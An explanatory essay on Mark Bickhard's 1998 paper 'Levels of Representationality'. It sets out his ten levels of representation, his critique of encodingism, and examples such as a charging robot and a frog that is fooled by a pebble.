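# Mark Bickhard's "Levels of Representationality" (1998): ten kinds of representation and how to tell which a system has

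## What the paper argues, and what it argues against

A mental representation is an inner state that is about something, such as a belief about the weather or a memory of a house. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. They use the word *content* for whatever makes a representation about a dog rather than about a cat or nothing. Most physical things aren't about anything, so anyone who thinks minds are part of nature has to explain how some physical states get content. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed many explanations but haven't agreed on one.

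Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, has been developing a theory of representation called *interactivism* since his 1973 doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago. According to this theory, representation arises from a system's indications of what it could do next. An animal's most basic representation of its surroundings is as a place where particular actions would work. Bickhard (2009) recalls that he began with a narrow focus on cognition, then found that he could not combine his theory with those in neighbouring fields because their basic assumptions differed from his.

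In *Levels of Representationality* (1998), published in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, Bickhard argues against the assumption that representation is a single kind of thing. He uses "representationality" to mean any property that leads us to say that a system represents or believes something. He distinguishes ten levels of it and argues that none consists in an inner state corresponding to an outer one.

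### What Dennett and Fodor have in common

Daniel Dennett's early view was that crediting something with beliefs means taking a stance towards it, which is useful when it helps predict behaviour. Lawn mowers, chess programs and people all count as having beliefs to the extent that the prediction works, and there is no further fact about what their beliefs consist in. Dennett later rejected that reading and argued that all intentionality derives from purposes. On this account, a machine gets its intentionality from the people who build and use it, and an animal gets it from natural selection. Bickhard replies that these relations are very different, because people interpret a page of text or a chess computer, but evolution doesn't interpret animals.

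Jerry Fodor holds that everyday talk of beliefs and desires describes the mind's machinery almost literally. A person can believe, hope or fear that it will rain, and can also believe that it will snow. Because the attitude and the proposition vary independently, Fodor concludes that they are distinct items inside the thinker. He applies the same reasoning within the proposition. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can in principle think "Mary loves John", so he argues that the thought must have parts that can swap places, and that those parts must themselves be representations, the symbols of an innate language of thought.

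Bickhard accepts the pattern but denies that the conclusion follows. The pattern implies only that whatever builds thoughts has several more or less independent degrees of freedom. Representational atoms would supply them, but chords built from pure sine waves, programs built from subroutines, and dances built from themes such as smoothness, rapidity and repetition all vary just as systematically.

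Sine waves and subroutines are the weaker examples because they are parts, so a defender of Fodor could say that they illustrate atomism. The dance is a better example, and Bickhard prefers it. Its smoothness and speed vary independently, yet smoothness is not a piece that one could cut out of the dance and put somewhere else. This defeats the claim that there *must* be atoms. It leaves open whether atoms are the best explanation, and "John" and "Mary" do seem to contribute the same thing wherever they stand in the sentence. Bickhard concedes that the point by itself settles nothing about representation.

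Bickhard is more interested in the fact that Dennett and Fodor each offer one account for every case. He traces this habit to Descartes, who drew a single division between the mental and everything else. Later thinkers gave up Descartes's separate mental substance but, according to Bickhard, kept the division. His own method is to describe various ways a system might work and ask, for each, whether we would say that such a system believes or represents things.

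### The case against encodingism

The usual account of representation is that an inner state represents an outer one because the two correspond, through causation, natural law, training or something similar. Bickhard calls this view *encodingism*. He criticises it briefly in the 1998 paper and at length in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993).

Correspondence is too common to be enough for representation. A stone's temperature follows that of the air, but the stone represents nothing. Activity in a retina corresponds to surfaces and edges in the room, but also to patterns of light, quantum events in the retinal cells and the behaviour of electrons in the surfaces. Defenders of the view therefore look for a restriction that picks out only the right correspondences. Bickhard answers that even if they found one, they would have a correct list of representations but no account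 of what gives each one its content.

Some correspondences clearly are representations, and Bickhard's standard example is Morse code. Three dots correspond to the letter S, which is useful because dots, unlike letters, can travel down a telegraph wire. But the dots mean S only to someone who already knows the letter and the rule. Bickhard calls this an encoding, a sign that stands in for another representation and takes its content from it. Bickhard (1998), in *Whither Representation?*, extends the point to natural signs. Smoke means fire, and a stream of neutrinos means fusion in the sun, only to someone who can already think about fire and fusion. We learn new facts from such signs, but they do not give us the ideas we need to read them.

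Suppose all representations were encodings, which get their content by standing in for other representations. One sign could borrow its content from another, and that one from a third, but the chain must end at some sign "X" that borrows from nothing else. If X is also an encoding, it can only stand in for itself, and "X represents whatever X represents" gives it no content. The bottom level must therefore have content but cannot have any, which is why Bickhard calls encodingism incoherent. He also argues that because representations did not exist at the Big Bang but exist now, content must have arisen from things without content, which borrowing cannot explain. Fodor's claim that our basic concepts are innate does not solve this problem, because it leaves unexplained how evolution produced them.

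This argument proves that borrowed content must eventually come from content that is not borrowed. A correspondence theorist can agree but deny that correspondences borrow their content. On this view, for a state to have dogs as its content is just for it to stand in the right causal relation to dogs, and no prior idea of dogs is involved. Bickhard needs a further premise, and he states most plainly in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* (1991) that a correspondence is an encoding because somebody knows about it. The correspondence account is circular only if the system itself must know what its state corresponds to, because it would then need a prior representation of that thing. The charge of incoherence therefore depends on the demand that content be content *for the system itself*, and the problem of error provides the best defence of that demand.

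If representation is just correspondence, a representation can never be false, because it exists only when the correspondence holds. Bickhard takes the case of an inner state that cows set off, and that horses also set off on dark nights. We want to say that the state is mistaken when a horse sets it off. But the state corresponds to cows or horses, so correspondence alone gives us no reason to deny that it represents "cow or horse" and is right every time.

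Fodor's remedy is *asymmetric dependence*. Horses set off the cow state only because cows do, but cows would set it off even if horses didn't. Bickhard objects that a poison molecule can mimic one of the body's control molecules and fit the same receptor on a cell. The poison's effect depends on the control molecule's in the same one-sided way, yet nothing in the cell represents anything. Fred Dretske appeals instead to what the organism has learned, and Ruth Millikan to what evolution or learning has selected the state for. Bickhard does not go into the details of these proposals, but objects that all of them rest on facts the organism generally has no way to check, such as its ancestry or which causes depend on which. Working these out takes a well-informed outsider.

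### Must a system be able to find its own mistakes?

The paper's argument depends mostly on this objection, which is not obviously right. People can hold a false belief until they die with no way to discover the error, and we do not usually conclude that the belief was about nothing.

Part of Bickhard's case seems to fail as it stands. He holds that if error depends on outside analysis, then intentionality depends on observers, who already have intentionality, so the explanation is circular. But Millikan's account relies on an animal's evolutionary history, which took place whether or not anyone studies it, so the account doesn't require an observer.

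Bickhard does better when he asks whose standard of correctness applies. If being wrong is enough for a state to count as a representation, he argues, then any observer can supply the meaning that makes it wrong, and that meaning belongs to the observer. Millikan could reply that history rules out arbitrary standards. I think most readers would agree that Bickhard's best answer concerns the effects of mistakes.

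Animals correct their course towards a goal and learn from failure, but a mistake can trigger correction or learning only if it makes a difference inside the animal. Content that only an outsider could find false would therefore not help explain how the animal learns. The preprint *representation and rationality* credits Bickhard, and several later writers who stress error correction, with making clear how content can play a causal part in guiding action. His condition is also fairly mild, since detection may be fallible and the system need not use the information. *i err therefore i think* (2019), which introduces a book built on his idea, makes the same complaint about his opponents, that Fodor, Dretske and Millikan allow for error without explaining how the system could detect it.

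*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, an article in *Mind & Language*, argues that the requirement that errors be detectable is unmotivated and too strong. Its test case is visual illusions, because some explanations of them posit representations that a theory with this requirement has to leave out. Bickhard could reply that a person who acts on an illusion may well discover the error. But that reply broadens "detectable" to cover whatever the whole person might discover in favourable circumstances, which makes the requirement exclude less.

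Bielecka and Marcinów (2017), in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*, accept the condition but raise a different problem about delusions. They define delusions as inaccurate representations that persist despite plain evidence against them. If a deluded animal cannot detect its error, then on Bickhard's account it is not misrepresenting anything, and so it has no delusion. Bielecka and Marcinów repair the account by adding Millikan's historical functions, which Bickhard had hoped to avoid.

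The requirement that error be detectable seems right for states from which a system learns, but too strict for all representations. The 1998 paper is easier to defend on this point than the 1993 article, because Bickhard's list now includes forms of representationality without detectable error and introduces the requirement only at the fourth level.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

Bickhard's strong claim is that standard accounts of representation are logically incoherent, and so cannot be true of anything. He admits that he only sketches the arguments for it in the 1998 paper, and refers readers to the 1993 article and to *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, the 1995 book he wrote with Loren Terveen.

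Most of the 1998 paper argues for a weaker claim, that systems that work in quite different ways would also behave in ways that lead us to credit them with beliefs, memories and language. If so, defenders of encoded symbols can no longer argue that theirs is "the only game in town", a phrase Bickhard takes from Fodor. They would have to show that these other systems don't really have beliefs, memories or language. A reader can accept this weaker claim while rejecting the incoherence argument, for instance by denying its premise about known correspondences.

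The weaker claim is also vulnerable, because our willingness to *describe* a system as believing things is poor evidence when Bickhard's own list starts with lawn mowers. He needs to show that such systems explain something that encoded symbols do not. He offers candidates, including the endlessly many beliefs that nobody has ever spelled out, such as the belief that the chair is not a bomb.

The difference in strength matters for a 1999 exchange in *Developmental Review*. In *On the cognition in cognitive development*, Bickhard (1999) criticised Andreas Demetriou and Athanasios Raftopoulos's theory of children's cognitive development for assuming that representation is encoding, an assumption he attributed to most psychologists. Demetriou, Raftopoulos and Kargopoulos (1999) replied in *Interactions, Computations, and Experience* that he had overlooked the levels at which their theory was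 already interactivist. They also called his criticism one-sided, because he treated interactivism as the only proper model of mind. They argued that interactivism, connectionism (the modelling of minds as trained networks), computationalism and experientialism can complement one another, each suiting different levels or phases of the mind's organisation and development.

This is compatible with the weaker claim but contradicts the strong one, because an incoherent account of representation cannot be right at any level of mind. Still, the two positions may be closer than they look. Bickhard admits encodings at his eighth level, as stand-ins for content that arose in another way, and a computational model might describe the processing of those stand-ins well. But he cannot accept that such a model explains where the content came from. Demetriou and colleagues present the approaches as tools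 for modelling cognitive architecture and change, and they can be useful for that without explaining the origin of content.

### The ten levels

Bickhard's list runs as follows:

1. **Pure intentional stance:** we talk as if the thing had beliefs, and claim nothing about its insides.
2. **Functional presupposition:** something must be true of the world for the system's way of pursuing its goal to work.
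3. **Interactive implicit definition:** the system sorts environments by the internal states in which they leave it.
4. **Functional interactive predication:** the system indicates that a certain procedure would work here.
5. **Procedural implicit definition:** a procedure picks out, without describing them, the conditions that would let it succeed.
6. **Situation image:** the system keeps an organised, updated set of indications of what it can do now and next.
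7. **Objects:** some patterns of possible interaction stay constant through most of what one does to them.
8. **Learning:** the system tries out new ways of working, and processes stand-ins apart from ongoing action.
9. **Language:** speakers act on their shared understanding of a situation.
10. **Consciousness and awareness:** a second system interacts with the first and so knows it.

The levels run in order of increasing differentiation and specialisation, with level 1 as a convenient zero point. They are not in order of emergence, evolution or design, and Bickhard thinks they could not be. Level 1 suggests why, since it is a way of talking about a system rather than a component that the system could acquire early and build on.

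He describes the series as only partially hierarchical. Some levels do depend on others. The situation image consists of indications of the kind found at level 4, and objects are patterns within the situation image. Presuppositions, by contrast, accompany the later levels all the way up, because every indication takes for granted more about the world than it makes explicit. Some of the divisions are a matter of convenience, and Bickhard says that for other purposes one could merge levels he has separated. Levels 3 and 5, for example, differ mainly in the use the system makes of a procedure. He also leaves out emotions, values, rationality and personal identity, so nothing hangs on there being exactly ten. (He contrasts all this with his separate series of knowing levels, whose order he does think is forced.)

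According to Bickhard, the ten kinds of representation share a family resemblance because they all belong to goal-directed systems that interact with their surroundings. Level 1 fits that description badly, since one can take a stance towards anything. The levels are hard to tell apart in practice because "it believes that the food is there" has the same form whichever level it describes. To distinguish them, one has to ask what else the system could do, and what it would do if things were different.

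## Deciding whether a system represents anything for itself

Bickhard's first five levels work as a series of questions about any system, though he did not write them as a checklist. Does talk of beliefs merely help us predict the system? What does its activity presuppose? How does it sort its surroundings, and what does it do with the result? The answers show whether any of the content we ascribe to the system is its own or all of it is ours.

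Every system passes level 1. Bickhard jokes that his lawn mower seems to be trying to enrage him. That description may help him predict when the mower will stall, but the description isn't evidence that the mower represents anything.

### What an activity takes for granted

Bickhard takes the idea behind Level 2 from the study of language. "The King of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, and so does "The King of France is not bald". If there is no king, neither sentence is appropriate. Bickhard extends this to activity. A thermostat can do its job only if heat doesn't leave the room faster than the furnace replaces it and the temperature doesn't swing around the set point faster than the switch can follow. These conditions are the thermostat's functional presuppositions. Nothing in the wiring represents them, because they are facts about the relation between the device and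 the room.

To identify a system's presuppositions, we first have to identify its goals, which can also be implicit. In Bickhard's simplified guided missile, a feedback circuit has the explicit goal of closing the gap between the missile's axis and the direction of an infrared signal. The missile also tends to destroy aeroplanes, which gives it an implicit goal that no circuit represents. Its guidance presupposes that the hot thing ahead is an aeroplane. If it is a decoy flare, the presupposition is false, but the missile can still close the gap perfectly with no internal fault.

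We tend to describe people's presuppositions as beliefs. Bickhard's example is John, who is so cautious around women that he acts as if they were dangerous. If we ask John, he may deny it and say that he is lonely and drawn to women. Or he may think over his past and agree that he seems to be afraid, but he would be inferring this from his behaviour, just as we did. Bickhard thinks we need only say that John's caution presupposes danger, though many of us would conclude that he has an unconscious belief. He points out that nobody posits an unconscious for a bird that feigns a broken wing.

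Bickhard has a better argument in the case of babies. Withdrawing when upset makes sense only if nobody will respond, and perhaps only if the baby is unworthy of a response. A young baby cannot think anything so complicated, so this presupposition can't be a hidden thought. But John, an adult who avoids women, could think that women are dangerous, so the argument doesn't apply to him. We would need to know whether he anticipates something bad when a woman starts talking to him. If he does, he has more than a presupposition, though his avoidance may keep him from finding out that he is wrong.

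### Sorting, then indicating

Suppose a system runs a procedure that acts on its surroundings and reacts to the results. When the procedure stops, it leaves the system in one of several final states, and which one depends partly on the surroundings. Bickhard gives no formula for this, but the following reconstruction makes his later steps easier to check. For a procedure S and a final state f, let

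E(S, f) = the set of environments in which S ends in f.

If S always ends, and always ends the same way in the same environment, each environment belongs to exactly one of these sets. Bickhard says that a final state *implicitly defines* its set, much as axioms in logic implicitly define the structures that satisfy them. A similar idea in computer science is an automaton that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. Unlike such an automaton, an interactive system affects what it receives next through its own outputs.

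This is level 3, and it involves very little information. The system is in one state rather than another, and it may be able to use that difference. It has no information about what the environments in the set have in common, or even that there is an environment. An observer who can see both the system and its environment may notice that a certain state nearly always occurs with flies and say that the state means "fly". Bickhard regards this as the encodingist's mistake.

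At level 4 the system uses the difference between its final states to decide what to do next. In Bickhard's example the current goal is G22 and a sorting procedure has ended in final state F87, so the system selects procedure P232. With another goal or another final state, it might have selected something else. F87 *indicates* P232, and Bickhard explains in *Robots and Representations* that an indication needs only a pointer to the part of the system that would carry out the procedure, plus pointers to the internal states in which the procedure should end.

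In the reconstruction, to indicate P is to treat the present environment e as belonging to E(P, f′) for some acceptable final state f′. The system has found that e belongs to E(S, F87), and it proceeds as if e also belonged to E(P232, f′). This is what Bickhard means by functional predication. He also states it as a generalisation, that F87 environments are P232 environments. One failure refutes the generalisation, but the same indication may still be correct the next time.

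The parts of this account can't be representations, or Bickhard would be explaining representation by representation. A goal therefore can't be a representation of the desired result. In the 1993 article, Bickhard treats it as a switch that passes control to a procedure while some condition is unmet, and out of the loop once the condition is met. The metal strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature, is such a switch. The anticipated outcomes must be internal for the same reason. In *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, Bickhard points out that a system that anticipated its new position relative to some food would already have to represent that position. But a system can check whether it has entered one of its own states without representing anything.

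At Level 5, a system that indicates P232 predicates of the environment whatever properties would allow P232 to end in an acceptable state. The system has no description of these properties. They are defined only implicitly, as the ones that would let the procedure succeed. Implicit definition is also used to sort environments, but for that the system must have run the procedure, and the sorting depends on which final state resulted. To indicate a procedure, the system need not have run it, and any acceptable final state will do. The same procedure can serve both uses, for example when the system indicates it, runs it, and then uses the particular result to decide what comes next.

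### A robot that registers a failure

A small robot, for example, might have to keep its battery charged. Its goal switch stays on while the battery reads below 60 per cent, and the battery now reads 42. Procedure S turns the robot in a full circle and records the brightest light on a scale from 0 to 100. S ends in the state BRIGHT if the reading is 70 or more, and in DIM otherwise. The lamp on the charging dock reads 85 and little else in the building reads above 40, so BRIGHT indicates procedure P. P drives the robot to the light, presses its contacts forward and measures the current for ten seconds. P ends in CHARGING, the only acceptable outcome, if the current is at least 0.5 amps, and in NO CURRENT otherwise.

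One afternoon the dock is out of sight and a patch of sunlight gives a reading of 78. S ends in BRIGHT, so the robot indicates P, drives into the sunlight, measures 0.0 amps and ends in NO CURRENT. The environment belonged to E(S, BRIGHT) but not to E(P, CHARGING), so the indication was false. The robot can detect the error without any concept of sunlight or a dock, by comparing the state it indicated with the state it is in. If it can learn, it might raise its threshold from 70 to 80, so that the lamp still counts as bright but that patch of sunlight does not.

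A true indication can still be useless. Suppose the robot finds the dock and measures 0.5 amps, but its battery is worn out and still reads 42 per cent. P has ended in the indicated state, but the goal switch is still on. Bickhard calls this an instrumental error and distinguishes it from the failure of the indication itself.

The robot example shows why Bickhard makes level 4 the minimum for representation. The missile's presupposition could be false, but the missile had no way of detecting that. A final state used only for sorting can't be false at all, since it implies nothing about what will happen next. An indication can turn out to be wrong, and the system's own state differs when it does. The system need not act on that difference, so a robot that ignored NO CURRENT and drove into the sunlight again would still have representation.

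The robot can't tell from NO CURRENT alone what went wrong. It would have ended in the same state at the real dock if the dock had lost power, its own contacts were corroded, or its current meter were broken. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard claims only that failure shows at least one of the interaction's presuppositions to be false. This is a problem for the idea that an indication predicates something of the *environment*, because if the contacts are corroded, the environment might be just as the robot took it to be. Bickhard can reply that interactive properties are relations between a system and its surroundings, so the robot predicated "I can charge here, as I now am", which was false. On this reply the robot is still in error, but E(P, f′) has to change whenever the robot's body does.

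The ambiguity also affects what the robot should do next. Bickhard notes that after a failure it is sometimes best to try again and sometimes to switch to something else. If P fails at three different lights, including one where it worked yesterday, the contacts are the more likely cause. But to work that out, the robot would have to keep and compare several results, which level 4 does not require.

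### The frog and the pebble

A frog's visual system scans the scene and ends in a state that normally occurs when there is a fly at a certain place, moving at a certain speed. So far this is only sorting, which is level 3. The state then indicates a tongue flick in that direction followed by eating, which is level 4. The flicking procedure implicitly defines the situations in which it would work, which is level 5. The actual presence of a fly or a worm is a level 2 presupposition. Our description, "The frog believes there's a fly", doesn't distinguish between these levels.

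If someone tosses a small pebble in front of the frog, the scan ends in the usual state and the frog flicks its tongue, but no meal follows. According to Bickhard, the frog can discover from this that it was not in a situation where it could flick its tongue and eat, but it does not discover that the pebble was not a fly. If it can learn, it may come to tell pebbles from food. He concludes that the content of the frog's representation was "tongue-flicking and eating is possible here" and that the frog need not represent flies at all.

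A pebble alone can't show whether the frog represents "fly" or "eating is possible", because both would be false. A scrap of meat dangled on a thread could, because the frog would catch and eat it. "Fly" would then be a mistake that never made any difference to the frog, while "eating is possible" would be true. Bickhard chooses the second, which fits what the frog could learn from. He can still say that flies explain why the mechanism evolved, since the indications would seldom have been true if the scan hadn't picked out flies often enough.

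Someone who agrees with Millikan that content comes from evolutionary history will answer that this history is why the frog's state means "fly". Bickhard again replies that the frog can't check its ancestry, but this counts against Millikan only if a system must be able to detect its own errors. So the frog illustrates that criterion well but isn't independent evidence for it.

Even "eating" may be more than the frog represents. If the procedure ends successfully whenever something goes down the throat, the frog registers a success when it swallows the pebble. What the frog represents depends on which internal states count as acceptable outcomes, and we can't infer that from the fact that frogs generally eat flies.

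### Is level 4 too cheap?

A heating controller with a set point of 20 degrees, for example, might run a heat pump when the outdoor sensor reads 5 degrees or more and a gas boiler when it reads less. Either should bring the water to 45 degrees within ten minutes. If it doesn't, a fault signal makes the controller switch to the other. The device seems to have everything it needs to represent something for itself: a goal, a way of sorting environments, two procedures that it can indicate, and an internal state that registers failure. The simplest case in Bickhard's 1993 article has the same structure, with a differentiator whose state A leads to strategy S120 and whose state B leads to S137.

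Bickhard can accept that a machine qualifies, since he says in *Robots and Representations* that moderately complex robots naturally involve representation. He could also set a stricter requirement that the controller doesn't meet. He distinguishes *triggering*, in which each condition sets off one response, from *selecting* among several indicated interactions by their anticipated outcomes. A frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk has to select between eating and jumping into the water, whereas the controller's sensor reading just triggers one heater or the other. But an engineer could easily make the controller meet a requirement for selection by having it list both heaters with their expected results and select one.

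The more serious worry is that the fault signal may register an error for us rather than for the system. Somebody chose the set point of 20, and a cold house is a problem for the people who live in it. If the switch counts as a goal only because we describe it as one, then failing to reach it is an error only from our point of view, and Bickhard's account has the same problem he finds in Fodor's and Millikan's. Bickhard does not resolve this in the 1998 paper. He admits that the notion of function has problems of its own, and refers readers to his 1993 article and to *The Whole Person*, a book he was then writing.

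### Systems that keep themselves going

The 1993 article had already proposed that a process serves a function when it helps to keep a system of the right kind in existence. A water molecule can persist in complete isolation as long as nothing breaks it, but a flame goes out if we cut it off from its surroundings. Physicists say that a process like the flame is *far from thermodynamic equilibrium*, meaning that it needs a continual exchange of matter or energy to keep going. Some of these processes, such as a chemical bath that something else has to keep refilling, depend wholly on outside help. A candle flame helps to keep itself going, because its heat keeps the temperature above the point of combustion, melts and vaporises more wax, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen. Bickhard calls such a process *self-maintaining*.

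Bickhard can say that the flame's heat serves a function without appealing to a designer, an observer or an evolutionary past, because whether the flame goes out doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. A lion that came into existence by accident would have no ancestors, but according to *Interaction and Representation*, its heart would serve a function from the start.

A candle has no other way to keep burning when its wax runs out, but a bacterium can change what it does. It keeps swimming while heading towards more sugar and tumbles when heading towards less. Bickhard's 1993 article calls this ability *recursive self-maintenance*, which means that a system has more than one way of maintaining itself and switches between them as conditions change. The idea remained central to his later work. *The Interactivist Model* grounds norms of function in thermodynamics and treats representation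 as emerging from one particular kind of function, and *The Whole Person* (2025) uses both the candle and the bacterium.

The test therefore has a second condition. The system must be able to register a failed indication, and success and failure must also affect its own continued existence. The heating controller has a control structure at least as elaborate as the bacterium's, but it fails the second condition because a cold house does nothing to it. The charging robot is harder to place. Charging keeps it running, but a robot with a flat battery stays intact until someone plugs it in, while a starved bacterium falls apart.

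In 1993 Bickhard wrote that recursive self-maintenance, as in the bacterium, already contains "a primitive version of interactive representation". The 2025 book, as quoted in Lundh's *Book review* (2025), draws a sharper contrast between the bacterium, whose detector triggers swimming or tumbling, and a frog that could go for a fly or a worm, which needs indications of both and a further process to select between them. Lundh takes representation to begin with creatures that can relate to alternative possibilities in this way. On that reading, the bacterium has something at stake but no indication separate from what it does, and it falls just short of level 4.

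One remaining difficulty is explaining malfunction. A kidney that has never worked still *has* a function, although it doesn't *serve* one. If functions are actual contributions to survival, it isn't obvious why this kidney is malfunctioning rather than simply lacking a function. Bickhard suggests that it has a function because it belongs to a class of kidneys that typically serve one, but he concedes that he leaves many of the issues unaddressed. Representation inherits some of this problem, since a false indication also hasn't done what it should. The problem is less serious for representation, however, because the indicated final state provides a standard within the system itself.

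The other difficulty is that a system may detect no failure in an interaction that kills it. A frog that swallows a poisonous insect enters every state it indicated, so by the 1998 criterion its indication was true. In the passages that Lundh quotes from the 2025 book, Bickhard counts an indication's functional presuppositions as part of its content, and they include whatever makes the interaction appropriate for that self-maintaining system. Poison violates them, so the later account seems to support the more natural verdict that the frog got something wrong. But the frog may die without detecting the mistake, and the more of its content comes from what keeps it alive, the less of that content it can be sure of checking for itself.

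## Telling the more complex kinds of representation apart

A dog that goes behind the sofa to fetch its ball might only have learned that going there works (level 4). It might have an organised set of indications about what it could do in each part of the room (level 6), or it might represent the ball as an object that is still there when out of sight (level 7). We would describe all three cases in the same words, so to tell them apart we have to change something and see what the dog does. Bickhard describes few actual tests, and most of those suggested here for levels 6 to 9 are extrapolations from his account. There are experiments with children for level 10.

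### A situation image kept ready

In a complex animal, one final state can indicate many procedures, and which ones it indicates can depend on the animal's other states. In Bickhard's notation, final state F87 might normally indicate procedure P232, but indicate P1033 if F378 is also set. Indications can also form chains, so that completing P232 would make P92 available. Working all this out only when it is needed takes time, so a system benefits from computing the usual indications in advance and keeping them up to date. Bickhard calls the result the *situation image*, and the process of building and updating it *apperception*.

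In Bickhard's example, seeing a glass of water indicates that one could take a drink, turn the glass to read the printing on the back, or pour out the water and fill the glass with Diet Coke. One could then offer someone the Coke and win their love. The indications that the system has already built make up the *explicit* situation image, and those that it could still build make up the *implicit* one, which has no limit.

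We could test for this once the dog has learned to push open the kitchen door and eat from its bowl. We let it watch someone carry the bowl into the garden. If it still pushes at the kitchen door when it is hungry, it may be acting out of habit. If it heads for the garden, pushing the door probably depended on what the dog could do afterwards. One such result wouldn't be conclusive, because the dog might have learned separately to follow people who carry bowls.

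The implicit situation image is part of Bickhard's answer to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969 for computer programs that reason from stored statements. A program with a statement that moving a book changes its location also needs statements that moving it doesn't change its colour, the colour of the walls, and so on without end. Philosophers now use the name more broadly, for the problem of how anyone can hold and use so many beliefs. In *Why Children Don't have to Solve the Frame Problems*, Bickhard argues that the problem comes from the false assumption that every belief is a separate item, since no finite mind could store them all. A system that can build indications as needed doesn't have to store them, just as someone who can add doesn't have to memorise every sum.

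We presuppose other "beliefs" without storing them. Taking a drink presupposes that the glass isn't glued to the table and that it holds water rather than acid. Because we can make some of these presuppositions explicit by thinking about them, we can easily make the mistake of assuming they were already in the situation image.

This answers the question of storage well, but the answer isn't unique to Bickhard's theory. A program with a few general rules could also derive endless conclusions as needed. Bickhard replies that combining explicit items would still leave out the presuppositions, since nobody derives those from anything.

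Relevance is a harder problem, because apperception could build endlessly many indications and has to build the useful ones quickly. Bickhard says apperception works by trial and selection and can go wrong, but this doesn't explain why it so often goes right the first time. Miracchi, in *Updating the Frame Problem*, agrees that formal processes alone can't reproduce intelligent behaviour except in restricted circumstances. She adds that computational representations may still play an important role in producing that behaviour, so the frame problem alone may not be a reason to look for another kind of representation.

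### Objects that survive being moved

Without representing objects, a system could include little in its situation image beyond what its last few interactions revealed. Representing objects lets it include more, because much of the world stays the same. If you carry a book into another room, shelve it or lend it to a friend, you can still read page 50 once you have the book back, but you can't if you burn it. Bickhard follows the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget in holding that we represent an object as a pattern of possible interactions that survives some kinds of treatment and not others. He isn't claiming that objects are made of interactions.

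Allen and Bickhard (2018), in *Stage fright*, say that children can represent objects by about age two, when they can get back to a toy through several steps, such as walking into the next room and opening the toy box. We could test the dog similarly by letting it watch us move the ball into a closed box in the hall. If it represents the ball as an object, it should go to the box and try to open it, even if it has never found a ball there. It also shouldn't search for a ball it has watched burn.

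Bickhard also introduces memory at this level. A system that represents lasting patterns already keeps track of distant things, and some systems can also reconstruct their own past activity. This is useful because a system never works out everything at the time. Someone who remembers a conversation may notice an implication she missed. But she rebuilds the memory with her current apperceptive procedures, so the memory may change as those procedures change.

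### Learning and the return of encodings

Campbell (2014), in *Giving Naturalism a Chance*, describes a bacterium that swims towards saccharine, which doesn't feed it. As far as we know, the bacterium can't learn to tell saccharine from sugar. A system that can learn has to change its own organisation, and Bickhard argues that it must do this by variation and selection. The environment can't imprint a successful procedure on the system, so the system has to construct one. It can't know beforehand which construction will work, because then it would have nothing to learn.

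A robot that raises a threshold after a failure learns in this minimal sense. Level 8 involves more, because Bickhard is interested in what makes learning efficient. A system that never learns usually runs fastest with a separate copy of each skill wherever it needs that skill. A learner organised this way would have to reinvent the skill for every new use, so it does better to keep skills in a common store and try them in new places, much as programmers write subroutines. Bickhard calls work done with these stored skills *off-line* processing, because it is separate from the system's current interactions.

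An off-line skill needs information from the situation image. It could use a pointer to the relevant part, but the situation image keeps changing as the system acts, so the information might change halfway through the calculation. A copy would stay the same, but it might be in the wrong form, since the skill developed for some other purpose. Bickhard concludes that the system needs procedures that translate parts of the situation image into a usable form and translate the results back. He calls these translations *stand-ins*.

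Stand-ins are encodings, like Morse code, and a system that processes them looks much like the symbol-processing mind that Bickhard rejects. But stand-ins get their content from the situation image, and nothing inside the system has to understand the code, because the translation is just a process with effects.

The argument doesn't show that every good learner must have translators. If all of a system's parts used the same format, plain copies would be enough. Bickhard replies that evolution and learning build opportunistically, so we shouldn't expect the parts to share a format. That makes translators likely in animals, but an engineer could choose a common format from the start.

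Transfer would be behavioural evidence for level 8. A child who has learned to unscrew jars might try the same twist on a stiff tap without relearning it. This would suggest that the skill is available outside the situation in which she learned it, but it wouldn't show whether she uses stand-ins or copies.

Bickhard also thinks that learning mostly runs from the general to the particular, whereas empiricists start with particular things and ask how we generalise from them. In his model, a final state picks out a whole class of environments from the start, and the system has to learn to make finer distinctions. Even recognising an individual has to be learned, and the system can get it wrong. For example, you may think you have been greeting one neighbour for years, then find out that you have been greeting identical twins.

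### Language as action on a shared situation

Bickhard says that if the only encodings are stand-ins, language can't work as people usually suppose, with a speaker putting a thought into words and a hearer decoding them. To decode a stand-in, the hearer would already have to know what it stood for in the speaker's mind, so she could never learn anything new from words.

His alternative starts from a problem that arises whenever two agents meet. What I can do depends on how you understand the situation, but that situation includes me and my understanding of you, and so on. We can stop this regress only by arriving at compatible understandings. Bickhard treats this as a *coordination problem*, in which each agent does well only if its choice fits the other's, and he calls a solution a *situation convention*. People change these shared understandings when they talk, so an utterance is an action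 and doesn't itself carry content from one person to another.

This explains why the same words have different effects in different settings. "The other one" refers to a different cup depending on which cup we were just discussing, much as "add two" gives a different result depending on the number you start with. It also explains why understanding can take trial and error, which Bickhard thinks is easiest to see when children learn to talk or when scholars interpret old texts.

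We could test for level 9 by changing what speaker and hearer have in common and then repeating the same sentence. We could also see whether they notice and repair a misunderstanding. A parrot trained to say "hello" when the door opens would fail both tests.

Bickhard omits several arguments from the 1998 paper and refers readers to his other work. His account there is more convincing about context than about novelty. If a stranger tells you that a bridge has collapsed in a town you have never visited, you learn something new, and the transmission view explains this simply. Bickhard can say that you build the new representation from what you already know about bridges and towns. But a defender of the transmission view could agree, and add that you build the right one because the words have fairly stable meanings that you and the stranger both know.

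### A second system that interacts with the first

Bickhard uses "awareness" for the ongoing activity of a system with a situation image. At level 10, a second system interacts with the first much as the first interacts with the world, and so comes to know the first system. He calls this *reflexive consciousness*. It allows a person to rehearse something, to plan by using the first system as a model of how the world would react, and to distinguish an utterance from its meaning.

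The second system starts a separate series that Bickhard calls the *knowing levels*. At the first knowing level, a system knows its surroundings. At the second, it knows the first level, and so on. Levels 1 to 9 of representationality all belong to the first knowing level, so Bickhard says the two series run at right angles. For example, a child might get better at representing objects and using language without moving up a knowing level.

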